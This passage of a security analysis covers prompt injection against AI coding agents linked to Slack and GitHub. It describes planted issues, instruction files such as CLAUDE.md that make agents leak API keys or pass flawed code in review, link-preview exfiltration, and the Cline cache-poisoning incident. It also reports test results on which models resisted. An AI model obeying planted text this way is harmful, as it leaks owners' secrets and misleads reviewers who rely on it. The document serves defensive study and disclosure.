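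Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so the Post asked Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the report. He concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better. But in Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026), he calls the risk of connecting third-party applications to company systems an enormous problem for everyone.

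The case is good evidence that ordinary business software belongs on a map of reach, but weaker evidence about agent connectors. The AI agents belonged to Cathedral, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that they planted text for one of Anthropic's own agents to read. Neither company has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell how the agents got from a sales or personnel tool to Slack messages. The tool may have held a Slack token or stored copies of the messages.

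It is also unclear why the intrusion stopped where it did. There may have been no path from the business systems to the source code and model weights. But Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it accessed, and Anthropic says it cut the researchers off. Either could also explain why the intrusion went no further, so the systems the researchers never entered may still have been reachable.

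## How can a chat message lead to a code repository, and the reverse?

Cathedral's agents reached Slack messages at Anthropic, but an attacker can do more with a company's chat than read it. Chat contains credentials and internal knowledge, because people paste keys into private channels and discuss security problems there before anyone has fixed them. An attacker can also plant instructions in a thread, since an agent that someone starts from that thread may act on anything in it. Staff are also likely to trust a message from the company's own agent and click a link in it, and that link can carry data out of the company.

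Strangers can get text into both Slack and GitHub. According to *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the security company PromptArmor, this text can enter Slack through channels shared with other companies, messages from third-party apps and uploaded files. On GitHub, it can arrive in issues, pull request descriptions, review comments, commit messages and README files. PromptArmor uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that handles private data, reads untrusted text and can act on outside systems. An agent connected to both Slack and GitHub can easily do all three.

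### Starting a coding agent from a thread

GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all let people start a coding agent by mentioning it in Slack. They differ in who can start an agent this way and whose access the agent uses.

| Agent | What it receives from Slack | Whose access it uses in a channel | Who may start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot | The entire thread | The Copilot app's | People with write access to every repository in the session, but not guests |
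| Anthropic's Claude Tag | Up to 50 messages from the thread, plus the channel's history | That of accounts an administrator set up for Claude | By default, anyone in the workspace, but not in channels that include guests |
| OpenAI's Codex | The request and the thread's history | The asker's | People who have connected their own accounts |

According to GitHub, in April 2026 Copilot used the asker's GitHub permissions for everything it did from Slack. It now does so only in direct messages. The write-access rule preserves some of the old protection, because someone who can't change a repository still can't use Copilot to change it. But one session can now cover up to 11 repositories with the same owner, so a request about one project may give the agent access to several others.

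Copilot also opens a separate "code channel" for each task. GitHub's August 2026 announcement said that anyone could join from the original thread and redirect the work. According to its current documentation, only people with write access can do that, but this restriction works only if the model can distinguish their instructions from other people's suggestions. Cursor's agent reads the entire thread, but only the person who owns a running agent can give it follow-up instructions, according to Cursor's *Slack*.

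Claude Tag checks the channel rather than the person. According to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, anyone in a connected workspace can use it by default, even without a Claude account, but it never works in channels shared with another company. Administrators can limit it to certain people. Once a session is running, anyone in the channel can redirect it by replying in the thread.

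Claude receives the first 50 messages of a thread, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*. If a developer warns near the end of a long thread that an earlier suggestion is unsafe, Claude may receive the suggestion without the warning. Deleting a message doesn't help once Claude has read it in a session.

When someone gives Codex a task in Slack, it looks through the environments available to that person and picks the one that best fits the request and the thread, according to OpenAI's *Use Codex in Slack*. Other people's messages in the thread could therefore affect which repository Codex changes, as well as what it changes there.

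### What an attacker with a Slack account could do

Suppose an attacker has taken over the Slack account of a marketing employee who has no access to the company's code. If that employee belongs to a channel where Claude Tag can reach a repository, the default settings let the attacker ask Claude directly for a change. Copilot and Codex would reject the request, but the attacker could still leave a message in a thread and hope that a developer later asks either agent to work from it.

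A developer's Slack account would be more useful to the attacker. The developer has probably already linked their GitHub account to the Slack app, so the attacker could start a Copilot session without logging in to GitHub. A strong GitHub password and a second login step would therefore offer little protection here.

Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) argues that companies using Claude Tag should treat channel membership as part of their access control. Claude uses the same credentials for everyone in a channel, and anyone can usually join a public channel. For services other than GitHub, those credentials may belong to the administrator who connected the service. Anthropic suggests limiting Claude's access in a channel to what the channel's least-privileged member should have. It also plans to add checks on individual users and approvals that each cover a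 single sensitive action.

An attacker may be able to trigger the agent without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes a version that follows the conversation in a channel and can start an investigation without a mention. In its example, one engineer suggests the cause of a problem, another posts evidence, and Claude opens a thread with the work already under way. This removes a point at which a person decides that a conversation is safe to hand over. Anthropic relied on that decision in its advice for an earlier product, Claude Code in Slack, which warned that Claude might follow directions from other messages and told users to mention it only in conversations they trusted.

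If an attacker gets Copilot or Claude Tag to open a pull request, a reviewer must still approve it before the main code changes. But according to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, Claude can start some build pipelines just by opening a pull request. It can also propose edits to the files that define those pipelines, though it can't approve a run that is waiting for a person's approval.

### From a public issue to private code

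Text can also move the other way, from a code repository to everything else an agent can reach. In May 2025, the Swiss security company Invariant Labs demonstrated part of this route using GitHub's MCP server.

In the demonstration, a user had one public and one private repository. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* reports that the user worked through Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, and that the agent could access private information because the GitHub MCP server acted with the user's own account. The attacker planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) says such an issue could take over the user's agent and make it leak data from private repositories.

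The agent could read both repositories because the user could, so its requests to GitHub were authorized and the attacker did not need a bug in GitHub's server. Two of the researchers told DevClass, in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, that developers could avoid the problem by checking and approving the agent's actions. They also suspected that many people choose "always allow" instead.

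A more dependable remedy would be to keep private repositories out of any session that reads public issues. Even if the agent followed the planted text, it would have no private code to leak. But it also couldn't use private code to investigate a publicly reported bug, which developers sometimes want it to do.

GitHub later added a narrower protection. GitHub (2025) reports that since August 2025 its hosted MCP server has checked what agents send to public repositories and blocked exposed secrets by default. This should stop an agent from posting a recognisable password or key, but it won't stop one from posting ordinary source code or business plans.

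Invariant's attack stayed within GitHub, but if the agent also had a Slack connector, an attacker could use a planted issue to request material from private channels. Slack advises users to think carefully before combining its MCP server with others. This is sensible, but each user must still work out which combinations are dangerous.

### Chat as a way out

Some private code reaches chat during normal work. By default, Codex posts its answer in the thread, and OpenAI acknowledges that the answer will often include sensitive information from the environment where Codex worked. Administrators on OpenAI's Enterprise plan can make Codex post only a link. Claude Tag links to a full record of the session, including each tool call, and anyone in the channel can open that record. A colleague without access to a repository may therefore be able to read parts of it in Slack.

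Private chat can end up in a repository too. GitHub warns that Copilot stores a chat thread's context in the pull requests and issues it creates. If a team starts a fix from a thread about a security incident, the details could reach everyone who can read the repository.

Data can leave the company through link previews. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the page to show its title and an image. An attacker who controls an agent could make it post a link that points to the attacker's server and includes private data in the address. Slack would then send the data to that server when it fetched the preview, even if nobody clicked the link.

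Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* demonstrated this with Anthropic's older Slack MCP server, which is no longer maintained. The attack could work even if the agent was allowed to post only in one private channel. A developer might well consider that setting safe, since the worst apparent outcome is an odd message that a few colleagues see. An app can prevent the attack simply by turning off link previews for the messages it posts, as Willison (2024) explains in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

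### The Slack AI finding of 2024

In August 2024, before companies widely connected coding agents to chat, PromptArmor reported a related weakness in Slack's own AI search that could let an attacker get information from a private channel they didn't belong to.

In PromptArmor's example, a user had put an API key, a credential for a software service, in a private Slack channel, and the attacker posted instructions in a public one. Slack AI drew on both public and private channels to answer the user's questions, so the attacker's message could enter the same context as the key. The answer then contained a link that would send the key to the attacker's server. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, notes that the user had to click the link for the key to be sent.

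According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker needed access to Slack, so this was mainly a risk from insiders and stolen accounts. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack patched the problem. PromptArmor also pointed out that Slack AI had just begun to use uploaded files in its answers. An outsider's instructions could therefore arrive in a document that an employee uploaded without knowing what it contained.

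In February 2026, Slack (2026) replaced a single search scope with several, including a separate one for public channels. A company can now let an agent search public channels but not private ones, which would keep a key like the one in PromptArmor's example out of the agent's results. The attacker's message would still reach the agent, and many of today's agents can do more than Slack AI, which displayed a link and relied on a user clicking it. An agent with write access could post a message or open a pull request itself.

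### Claude Tag under test

Two security companies tested Claude Tag in 2026 and came to different conclusions about who can give it instructions. Tego AI found that it responded to bot messages containing "@Claude" as plain text, without a real Slack mention. Tego's press release, *Tego AI Finds Claude Tag Slack Integration Can Trigger Unauthorized Enterprise Actions* (CyberNewswire, 2026), describes how bot messages got Claude to retrieve internal information, publish it in Slack and delete the original. This would be serious if it worked in ordinary workspaces, because many companies use bots to post customer tickets and alerts that contain text from outsiders.

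Anthropic disputed that bot messages or plain text start a session under the default settings. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Tag* supports Anthropic on bot messages, which Claude Tag ignored in its tests. Tego's and Pluto's results could both be right if their workspaces had different settings. Until someone reproduces Tego's result, companies can guard against the possible attack by keeping Claude Tag out of channels where bots post strangers' text, as Tego recommends.

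Pluto planted instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and repository documentation, and Claude refused every harmful one. In the most realistic test, a repository's documentation contained an instruction to include details of the reporter's computer settings in bug reports. The researchers told Claude to run some failing tests and report the bug. Claude filed the report on GitHub but left out the sensitive details and flagged the instruction as an attempt to extract data.

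Pluto also found a safeguard in the software around the model. The tool that fetches a channel's history labels the messages as untrusted data before Claude reads them. In other tests, which looked for a confused deputy, Claude would not summarise a private channel when asked from outside it, even by a member.

Claude's memory was less well contained. After one user saved a harmless fact in a public channel, Claude repeated it word for word to another user who asked about it in a different channel, and later brought it up without being asked. A false statement about how a company releases its software could spread the same way and influence a coding task in a channel the attacker never joined, though Pluto did not test this.

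These results are encouraging, but Pluto cautions that it tried a limited set of attacks and that the model may respond differently another time. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the results may not hold for later models. Pluto and Tego both sell protection for workplace AI, so both have a commercial reason to find problems. That makes Pluto's largely favourable result on planted instructions somewhat more persuasive.

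### Real attacks and demonstrations

| Crossing | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public Slack channel to private channel | Demonstration, 2024 | Slack AI could pass a private key to an attacker if the user clicked a link |
| Public GitHub issue to private repository | Demonstration, 2025 | The agent leaked private data |
| Planted text to an outside server, through Slack | Demonstration, 2025 | A link preview carried the data out |
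| Bot message in Slack to another company system | Demonstration, 2026 | Claude deleted the original information; Anthropic disputes that this works by default |
| Planted text in Slack or GitHub to an action by Claude Tag | Tests, 2026 | Claude refused the harmful instructions |

None of these cases involved a real victim, and none went all the way from planted text in Slack to a changed GitHub repository. The closest demonstration is CurXecute, which went from a Slack message to a programmer's machine.

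Attackers have taken data from chat, but none of the following cases shows an attacker using an agent to move between chat and code. PromptArmor mentions leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter, which show that chat holds valuable information. The Salesloft Drift attacker started in GitHub and ended up with a chat agent's tokens, but stole them rather than tricking the agent. The Cline case may be a real attack that began with a planted GitHub issue, but its agent worked in a build pipeline and had no part in the company's chat.

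Maple knew of no active attacks of that kind when writing *The Dark Side of “Just Hooking Up” AI Agents to GitHub*, after Invariant's demonstration. This is weak evidence that none have happened since, because agents have become more common and a successful attack could look like ordinary work in both services' logs.

The simplest way for an attacker to get from chat to code is to take control of the Slack account of someone who can start a coding agent, then ask the agent for a change. This requires no planted text, and the agent makers' documentation shows that the agent would accept the request. Companies therefore have good reason to protect these people's Slack accounts as carefully as their GitHub accounts, whether or not anyone has yet carried out such an attack.

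## How does text in a repository lead to the build system and its secrets?

An attacker who gets text into a repository may be able to start a job in the build pipeline, and that job may hold credentials the attacker has no right to use. The text could be a code change that an agent wrote after reading a Slack thread, or an issue that a stranger opened on GitHub.

A pipeline needs powerful credentials because it publishes packages and updates live services. It also has to respond to people who lack those credentials, because it tests their contributions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) calls the result privilege amplification. An agent in a tightly restricted sandbox can still start workflows with production credentials, wider network access and permission to deploy.

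Ordinary workflows run commands that their maintainers wrote in advance, which limits the danger. When a step is an agent, a stranger's text can influence which commands run. Goel tested a simple agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a tool for running pipelines. Without safeguards, it behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when a repository file contained planted instructions, and in all ten when a pipeline script sent out secrets. Goel designed these scenarios to show the problem, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in real companies.

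### Two triggers for a pull request

Outsiders usually propose changes by opening a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub offers two main ways to start a workflow when such a pull request arrives.

With `pull_request`, GitHub runs the pull request's version of the workflow file, so an outsider can rewrite the job. GitHub therefore gives the job a read-only token and withholds the repository's other secrets. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the repository's own version of the workflow file, and the job can have secrets and a token with write access. Maintainers use this trigger for tasks such as labelling outside contributions. The trigger becomes dangerous if the job downloads and runs the contributor's code, a mistake that programmers call a "pwn request".

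GitHub has made this mistake harder to exploit. In *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub announced that these workflows would always come from the default branch, the main version of the code. Before that, an attacker could aim a pull request at an old branch whose workflow still had a flaw the maintainers had fixed elsewhere. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) released a new version of checkout, the standard step that copies a repository's files onto the runner. It blocks the common forms of pwn request. GitHub planned to add the block to older supported versions in July, but a workflow tied to one exact version has to be upgraded separately.

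| What starts the job | Whose workflow file runs | What the job holds by default |
|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a fork | The contributor's | A read-only token and no other secrets |
| `pull_request` from a branch in the same repository | The contributor's | The workflow's usual token and secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The repository's | The workflow's usual token and secrets |
| A new issue or comment | The repository's | The workflow's usual token and secrets |

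Coding agents often work on a branch inside the repository. According to RunsOn, which supplies runners for GitHub Actions, jobs on such a branch get the usual secrets because the author already has write access. But an agent with write access may be following text from someone without it. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot's changes partly addresses this. Since June 2026, GitHub has also required someone with write access to approve jobs before they run on pull requests that a workflow opens with its `GITHUB_TOKEN`. This newer rule doesn't appear to cover pull requests that an agent opens with its own app's token.

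GitHub applies none of the caution it uses for forks to issues and comments. That made sense when only people read issues, because an issue contains no code for the runner to execute. But if an agent that can run commands reads an issue, the text can have much the same effect as code.

### What the agent finds on the runner

By default, the checkout step also saves the job's `GITHUB_TOKEN` on the runner's disk so that later steps can use Git without logging in again. The token is encoded but not encrypted, so an agent that can read the file can read the token. A maintainer can stop the step from saving the token by changing one setting.

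Checking out a repository can also give the agent instructions that it will trust. Coding agents look in a repository for a file that explains how the project works and what its owners want. Anthropic's Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, OpenAI's Codex reads `AGENTS.md`, and Google's Gemini CLI reads `GEMINI.md`. The agent's software loads this file before the review begins and treats it as if it came from the operator (whoever set up the agent).

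During an automated review, the files on the runner include the contributor's proposed changes. If the contributor has added or edited the instruction file, the agent follows instructions from the person whose work it is supposed to check, even if nobody has merged the pull request.

### GitInject's live tests

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave under these conditions in real GitHub workflows. For each run, the test software created a temporary repository, installed a workflow, and opened a pull request or issue with planted text. Once the job finished, the software checked what had happened and deleted the repository. No person approved the job before it started.

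The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios in five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each scenario five times. Where possible, they judged success by checking the repository, for example for a credential in a comment. When the aim was to make a reviewer miss a flaw, a Gemini model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict.

Not every scenario suited every workflow, so the researchers tested 23 combinations. Fifteen of the attacks succeeded, and every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one that the researchers rated high severity.

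| Attacker's aim | Combinations tested | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewer miss a flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Discover private information | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's AI bill | 4 | 4 |

The successful attempt to discover private information used a Cline workflow that responded to anyone who mentioned it in a comment. The agent posted a list of the owner's private repositories where any reader of the issue could see it. In the billing attack, a very long pull request description cost the owner $1.11 when the model complied and still cost $0.32 when it refused, because the owner pays for the text the model reads.

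### A pull request's description and an instruction file

Where the attacker put the text made a large difference. The table counts the attacks that worked against each model, leaving out the billing attack and the tests of Cline's workflow.

| Model | Text in a pull request or issue | Text in an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
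| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted everything in the pull request or issue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the instruction files. All three Gemini models withheld their agent's API key in every run when the request for it was in the pull request's description, but revealed it in every run when the same request was in `GEMINI.md`.

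In another attack, which needed no stolen credential, a pull request added a security module that compared secret values in a way that could leak information through timing. It also added a file instructing the reviewer, Claude, not to comment on such comparisons, on the grounds that a separate security team handled them. Claude called the comparisons fine and raised only minor points. Without the file, it found the flaw. Misleading reviews like this do the most damage where people rarely check changes themselves.

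Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software has loaded an outsider's file as the owner's instructions, the model can't tell who wrote it. That seems right, but the model can still refuse because of what the file asks for. A request to publish a credential is suspicious whoever makes it. But a real owner could easily ask the model to leave certain code to another team, so a model that always refused would sometimes disobey the people it works for. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of request, though the tests don't show how they would treat the second kind if it came from a real owner.

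The test results are not enough to conclude that newer models will solve the problem. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models tested from their companies, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini tested, followed both instruction files. All nine models tested are also older than their companies' current models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Those may do better, but a maintainer would need to test them before relying on that.

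### How far the GitInject results extend

On GitHub, all five runs of each test gave the same result. With so few runs, a model that resisted an attack every time could still have a true failure rate as high as 43%, and an attack that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 57%. The results don't seem to depend on exact wording, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers reworded two attacks ten times each, and every version worked in the instruction file but failed in the pull request's description.

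The choice of trigger also limits what the tests show. Google's example workflow uses `pull_request`, but the researchers changed it to `pull_request_target` so that jobs on outside pull requests would have access to secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Claude and Codex workflows kept `pull_request`. Under GitHub's rules, a job started from a fork would not normally receive the key an agent needs to call its model, and its token would be read-only. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most clearly to repositories that have relaxed these rules, or to pull requests from a branch inside the repository. An attacker who steers a coding agent from Slack might be able to make it open a pull request from such a branch.

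Instruction-file attacks also work outside GitHub. The researchers wrote similar Claude workflows for GitLab, another code-hosting service, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two instruction-file attacks worked in all five runs on both. On Hugging Face, the credential theft also worked every time from the pull request's description, though it had always failed from there on GitHub and GitLab. This may be because the Hugging Face agent does not separate a contributor's text from its operator's instructions, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

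### Why simulators missed the attacks

Researchers often test agents in a simulator, which intercepts each command and returns made-up output. Isbarov and colleagues compared three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of the same 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, fourteen attacks succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten (71%), and the other two simulators missed all fourteen.

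The simulated runner lacked some things that exist on a real one, such as the token that checkout leaves behind. When an agent followed the planted text and looked for that token, the simulator had none to return and recorded the attack as a failure, even though the agent had done what the attacker asked. The simulators also had no equivalent of software that loads an instruction file and treats it as the owner's orders.

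AgentDojo also wrongly predicted success for eight of the 55 attacks that failed on GitHub. In those eight cases, the real runner hid a credential or blocked a network connection.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results about 80% of the time, slightly more often than AgentDojo. That overall accuracy is misleading, because a program that predicted failure for every attack would have scored the same. The researchers point out that these simulators weren't designed to model build runners, and that adding the missing details would narrow the gap. A company that tests a coding agent in a simulator still shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that its pipeline is safe.

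Live testing can also rule out attacks. In one planned scenario, text in a failed test's output led Claude to move a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked five times from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started from an outsider's fork, because GitHub left out information that the workflow needed.

### Three disclosures and what the vendors changed

The security company Aikido had described the general pattern in December 2025 under the name PromptPwnd. In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman identified workflows that put a stranger's text into a prompt and gave the agent both credentials and tools. One was in Google's Gemini CLI project, where an agent sorted new issues. In a private copy with test credentials, a planted issue made the agent write its credentials into the issue, so an attacker would not have needed a server to receive them. Google fixed the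 workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

The workflow steps that Anthropic and OpenAI provide for their coding agents respond by default only to people with write access. Daelman also showed that maintainers can change a setting in each step to let anyone trigger it, though Codex is vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakens a second protection. With Anthropic's step open to everyone, Aikido could almost always get a privileged GitHub token, even when Claude fetched the issue itself. Keeping a stranger's text out of the original prompt is therefore not enough to make it safe.

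In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published Comment and Control, which used the same attack pattern against agents from three companies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that instructions planted in titles and comments led the agents to expose credentials through GitHub's own comments and logs. The Claude and Gemini workflows started automatically. Copilot started only after someone assigned it the issue, but the attacker could hide the instructions from that person.

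| Agent | Vendor's response | What remained, according to Guan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Rated the problem critical and blocked one tool | The agent still had more tools than a security review needs |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Added warnings to the agent's instructions | The agent kept the same tools |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Called the problem a known architectural limitation | Credentials and untrusted text were still in the same environment |

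Guan did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix, so his view that the method would still work with different text is a judgment about the design. That judgment is reasonable because blocking one tool closes only one path to the credential, and the agent still reads text from the same strangers.

In June 2026, Microsoft published research in which planted text made Claude Code use its file-reading tool to read its own API key. Anthropic had removed sensitive credentials from the sandbox where Claude Code ran shell commands, but the file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox. GitHub's scanner for exposed secrets did not catch the key. Microsoft had reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive files.

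Microsoft began this research after seeing people attempt prompt injection in public repositories that used several vendors' agents. In one case, an issue that looked like a feature request led an agent to propose adding hidden code to a documentation site. If someone had merged the change, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a fork of a major project, and Microsoft thinks whoever wrote the issue was using the fork to test what worked.

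### How common are exploitable workflows?

These disclosures show what can go wrong but not how often maintainers create the conditions for it. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 workflows that use AI. They wrote a program to trace an outsider's text from where it enters a workflow to where it could trigger an action.

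Text in a repository can steer an agent directly, or it can influence a model's output, which an ordinary script then uses. In OpenAI's public Codex repository, for example, a model read each new issue and suggested labels, and a later job applied them. A model with no tools can still cause harm if a script acts on its output without checking it.

The program found 881 workflows with a path of this kind. In 362 of them, an effective check, such as a rule that only maintainers could start the agent, limited who could use the path. The program flagged the other 519, and after reviewing them by hand, the researchers judged 496 exploitable, about 3.7% of the whole sample. An attacker could get in through issue text in 429 of them.

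The share of workflows that were exploitable varied greatly with the action, or reusable step, that they used to call a model. The following shares are the number of exploitable workflows that used each action divided by the total number that used it.

| Action | Workflows | Exploitable | Share | Built-in control over who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's `claude-code-action` | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
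| OpenAI's `codex-action` | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Anthropic's `claude-code-base-action` | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Google's `run-gemini-cli` | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub's `ai-inference` | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

This is fairly strong evidence that safe defaults help, particularly because maintainers had added an effective check to the workflow itself in only 56 of the 881 cases. But the actions also do different jobs. GitHub's action mostly returns text for a script to use, and many maintainers may have copied the same flawed example. Seven of the 26 workflows whose maintainers replied to the researchers were named `summary.yml`.

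The cases counted as "exploitable" vary widely in potential harm. In 79% of them, the researchers found that an attacker could change something on GitHub, which might mean publishing a secret or only adding a wrong label. In 62%, the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool. The researchers judged this by reading the workflows and did not attack the live projects.

The number of vulnerable workflows is probably higher. When the researchers checked 400 warnings that only other scanners had raised, they found 13 real problems that their program had missed. They also traced text from issues, pull requests, comments and commits but not from instruction files, so the 0.2% figure for Anthropic's main action excludes the attack that worked best in GitInject.

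That action is also widely used, with about 30,300 workflow files referring to it in a September 2026 search by Isbarov and colleagues.

Fixes were slow. Of the 496 problems, 153 were still open even though other people had already reported them publicly. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new ones, but 102 of those repositories had no private way to receive a report. They reported the other 85 and, by the time they published, had heard back about 26, of which 24 had been accepted or fixed.

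### When a person approves what they can't see

In 2025, a team at IBM Research tested a commercial assistant that fixed bugs reported on GitHub. The assistant started only when a developer added a label to an issue, a requirement that a company might expect to reduce problems. The assistant's makers reasoned that anyone who added the label had consented to whatever it did next.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) showed that this consent gave little protection. Someone with permission only to open issues could include instructions that the assistant received but GitHub's page did not display, so the developer would see an ordinary bug report and add the label. The assistant also tended to rely on the report when it conflicted with the code, so a false error message could lead it to recommend a harmful change.

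The testers then moved from the repository to the computers that ran the assistant. The assistant could use only approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. Its container, which should have isolated it from the rest of the system, could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories connected to the service. One issue could therefore expose code from projects the attacker could not otherwise read. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

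The testers worked on a separate copy of the system and could see its source code, which sped up their search. They believe a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside. The assistant ran on the open models of the time. A newer model might follow the hidden text less often, but the container would still be insecure.

### The Cline incident

The closest thing to a real attack through an AI agent in a pipeline comes from Cline's repository. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands. The job could read the code and write to issues, but it had no permission to change the code and no token for publishing Cline.

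Security researcher Adnan Khan found a path to those tokens and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). An attacker could write an issue title that made Claude run the attacker's code on the runner. That code could alter the build cache, a store of files that jobs reuse to save time. Cline's nightly release job used the same cache, so it could load the altered files and run the attacker's code where the publishing tokens were available. The tokens were meant for nightly test versions but could also publish ordinary releases.

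This path would not have been visible in the issue-sorting job's permissions. A map like the one for Fernhill would need to show the cache as its own point, with one arrow leading to it from one workflow and another leading from it to a second workflow.

Khan demonstrated only the start of the chain. Using his own API key and a copy of the repository, he got Claude to run outside code on every attempt. He inferred the later steps from how GitHub's cache worked and from his experience with similar flaws elsewhere. He reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several times to get a response, and published on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

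Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. The exposed token kept working, and npm's management page did not show it. On 10 February, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish Cline 2.3.0. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the release affected people who installed it during a period of about eight hours. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

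| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A planted issue title could make Claude run outside code | Khan reproduced it in a copy of the repository |
| That code could reach the publishing tokens through the cache | Khan's analysis, which Cline accepts |
| Someone tampered with the cache before Khan published | Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February |
| Someone used an exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0 | Cline and its advisory confirm it |
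| The attacker got that token through the planted title and the cache | Outside investigators infer it from public records |

The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), calls the token compromised but does not explain how anyone obtained it. Cline's longer account describes the flaw as the background to the release but includes no logs showing the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that no one has publicly confirmed the exact method.

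*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides the best evidence for the last row. Bargury recovered a deleted issue of 28 January from public archives, and its title closely resembled Khan's test. Khan had run his tests in a public repository, and Bargury concludes that a bug hunter found them there, stole the credentials and later published the altered release. The timing fits the suspicious failures in the nightly jobs. Bargury has high confidence in this account, but the evidence linking the issue to the release is indirect.

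If he is right, the theft came almost two weeks before Khan's post, so the post did not give the attacker the idea. The advisory rates the incident as low severity because OpenClaw is not malware. That rating reflects what users received, but the attacker could have used the same token to send them malware for eight hours. Revoking the right token on 9 February would have prevented the release, however the attacker got it.

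## Why do pull requests to little-watched repositories matter?

Cline's issue-sorting workflow did not have permission to publish, but it shared a cache with a job that did. Separate repositories can be connected in a similar way. A low-scrutiny repository is one whose changes get little review even though other systems trust its contents or pipeline.

Some of these repositories have a single maintainer who looks at changes in their spare time. Others merge a change automatically once the tests pass. Many contain documentation, examples or small build tools that a company doesn't think of as part of its product. Light review makes sense there because most mistakes are easy to fix. It becomes a problem if nobody reconsiders how carefully to check changes after someone gives the repository a powerful credential or another project starts to depend on it.

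A popular repository can still get little scrutiny. The awesome-go repository, a list of software for the Go programming language, has more than 140,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). In February 2026, an attacker used its automatic pull request checks to steal a token with permission to edit the list and merge pull requests, according to Sharma's *hackerbot-claw* (2026).

### Four ways out

An attacker who gets into a low-scrutiny repository usually wants something beyond it. There are four common ways to get there.

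| Way out | What connects the two systems | What people guarding the other system see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secrets | A job in the minor repository can use a credential that also works elsewhere | A valid account making a change |
| Shared build actions | Other pipelines run the minor repository's code as one of their steps | No change in their own repository |
| Packages that others install | The minor repository publishes software, or helps to build it | A new version from the usual publisher |
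| Automatic updates | Other systems fetch the latest version without asking anyone | Often nothing until the new version is running |

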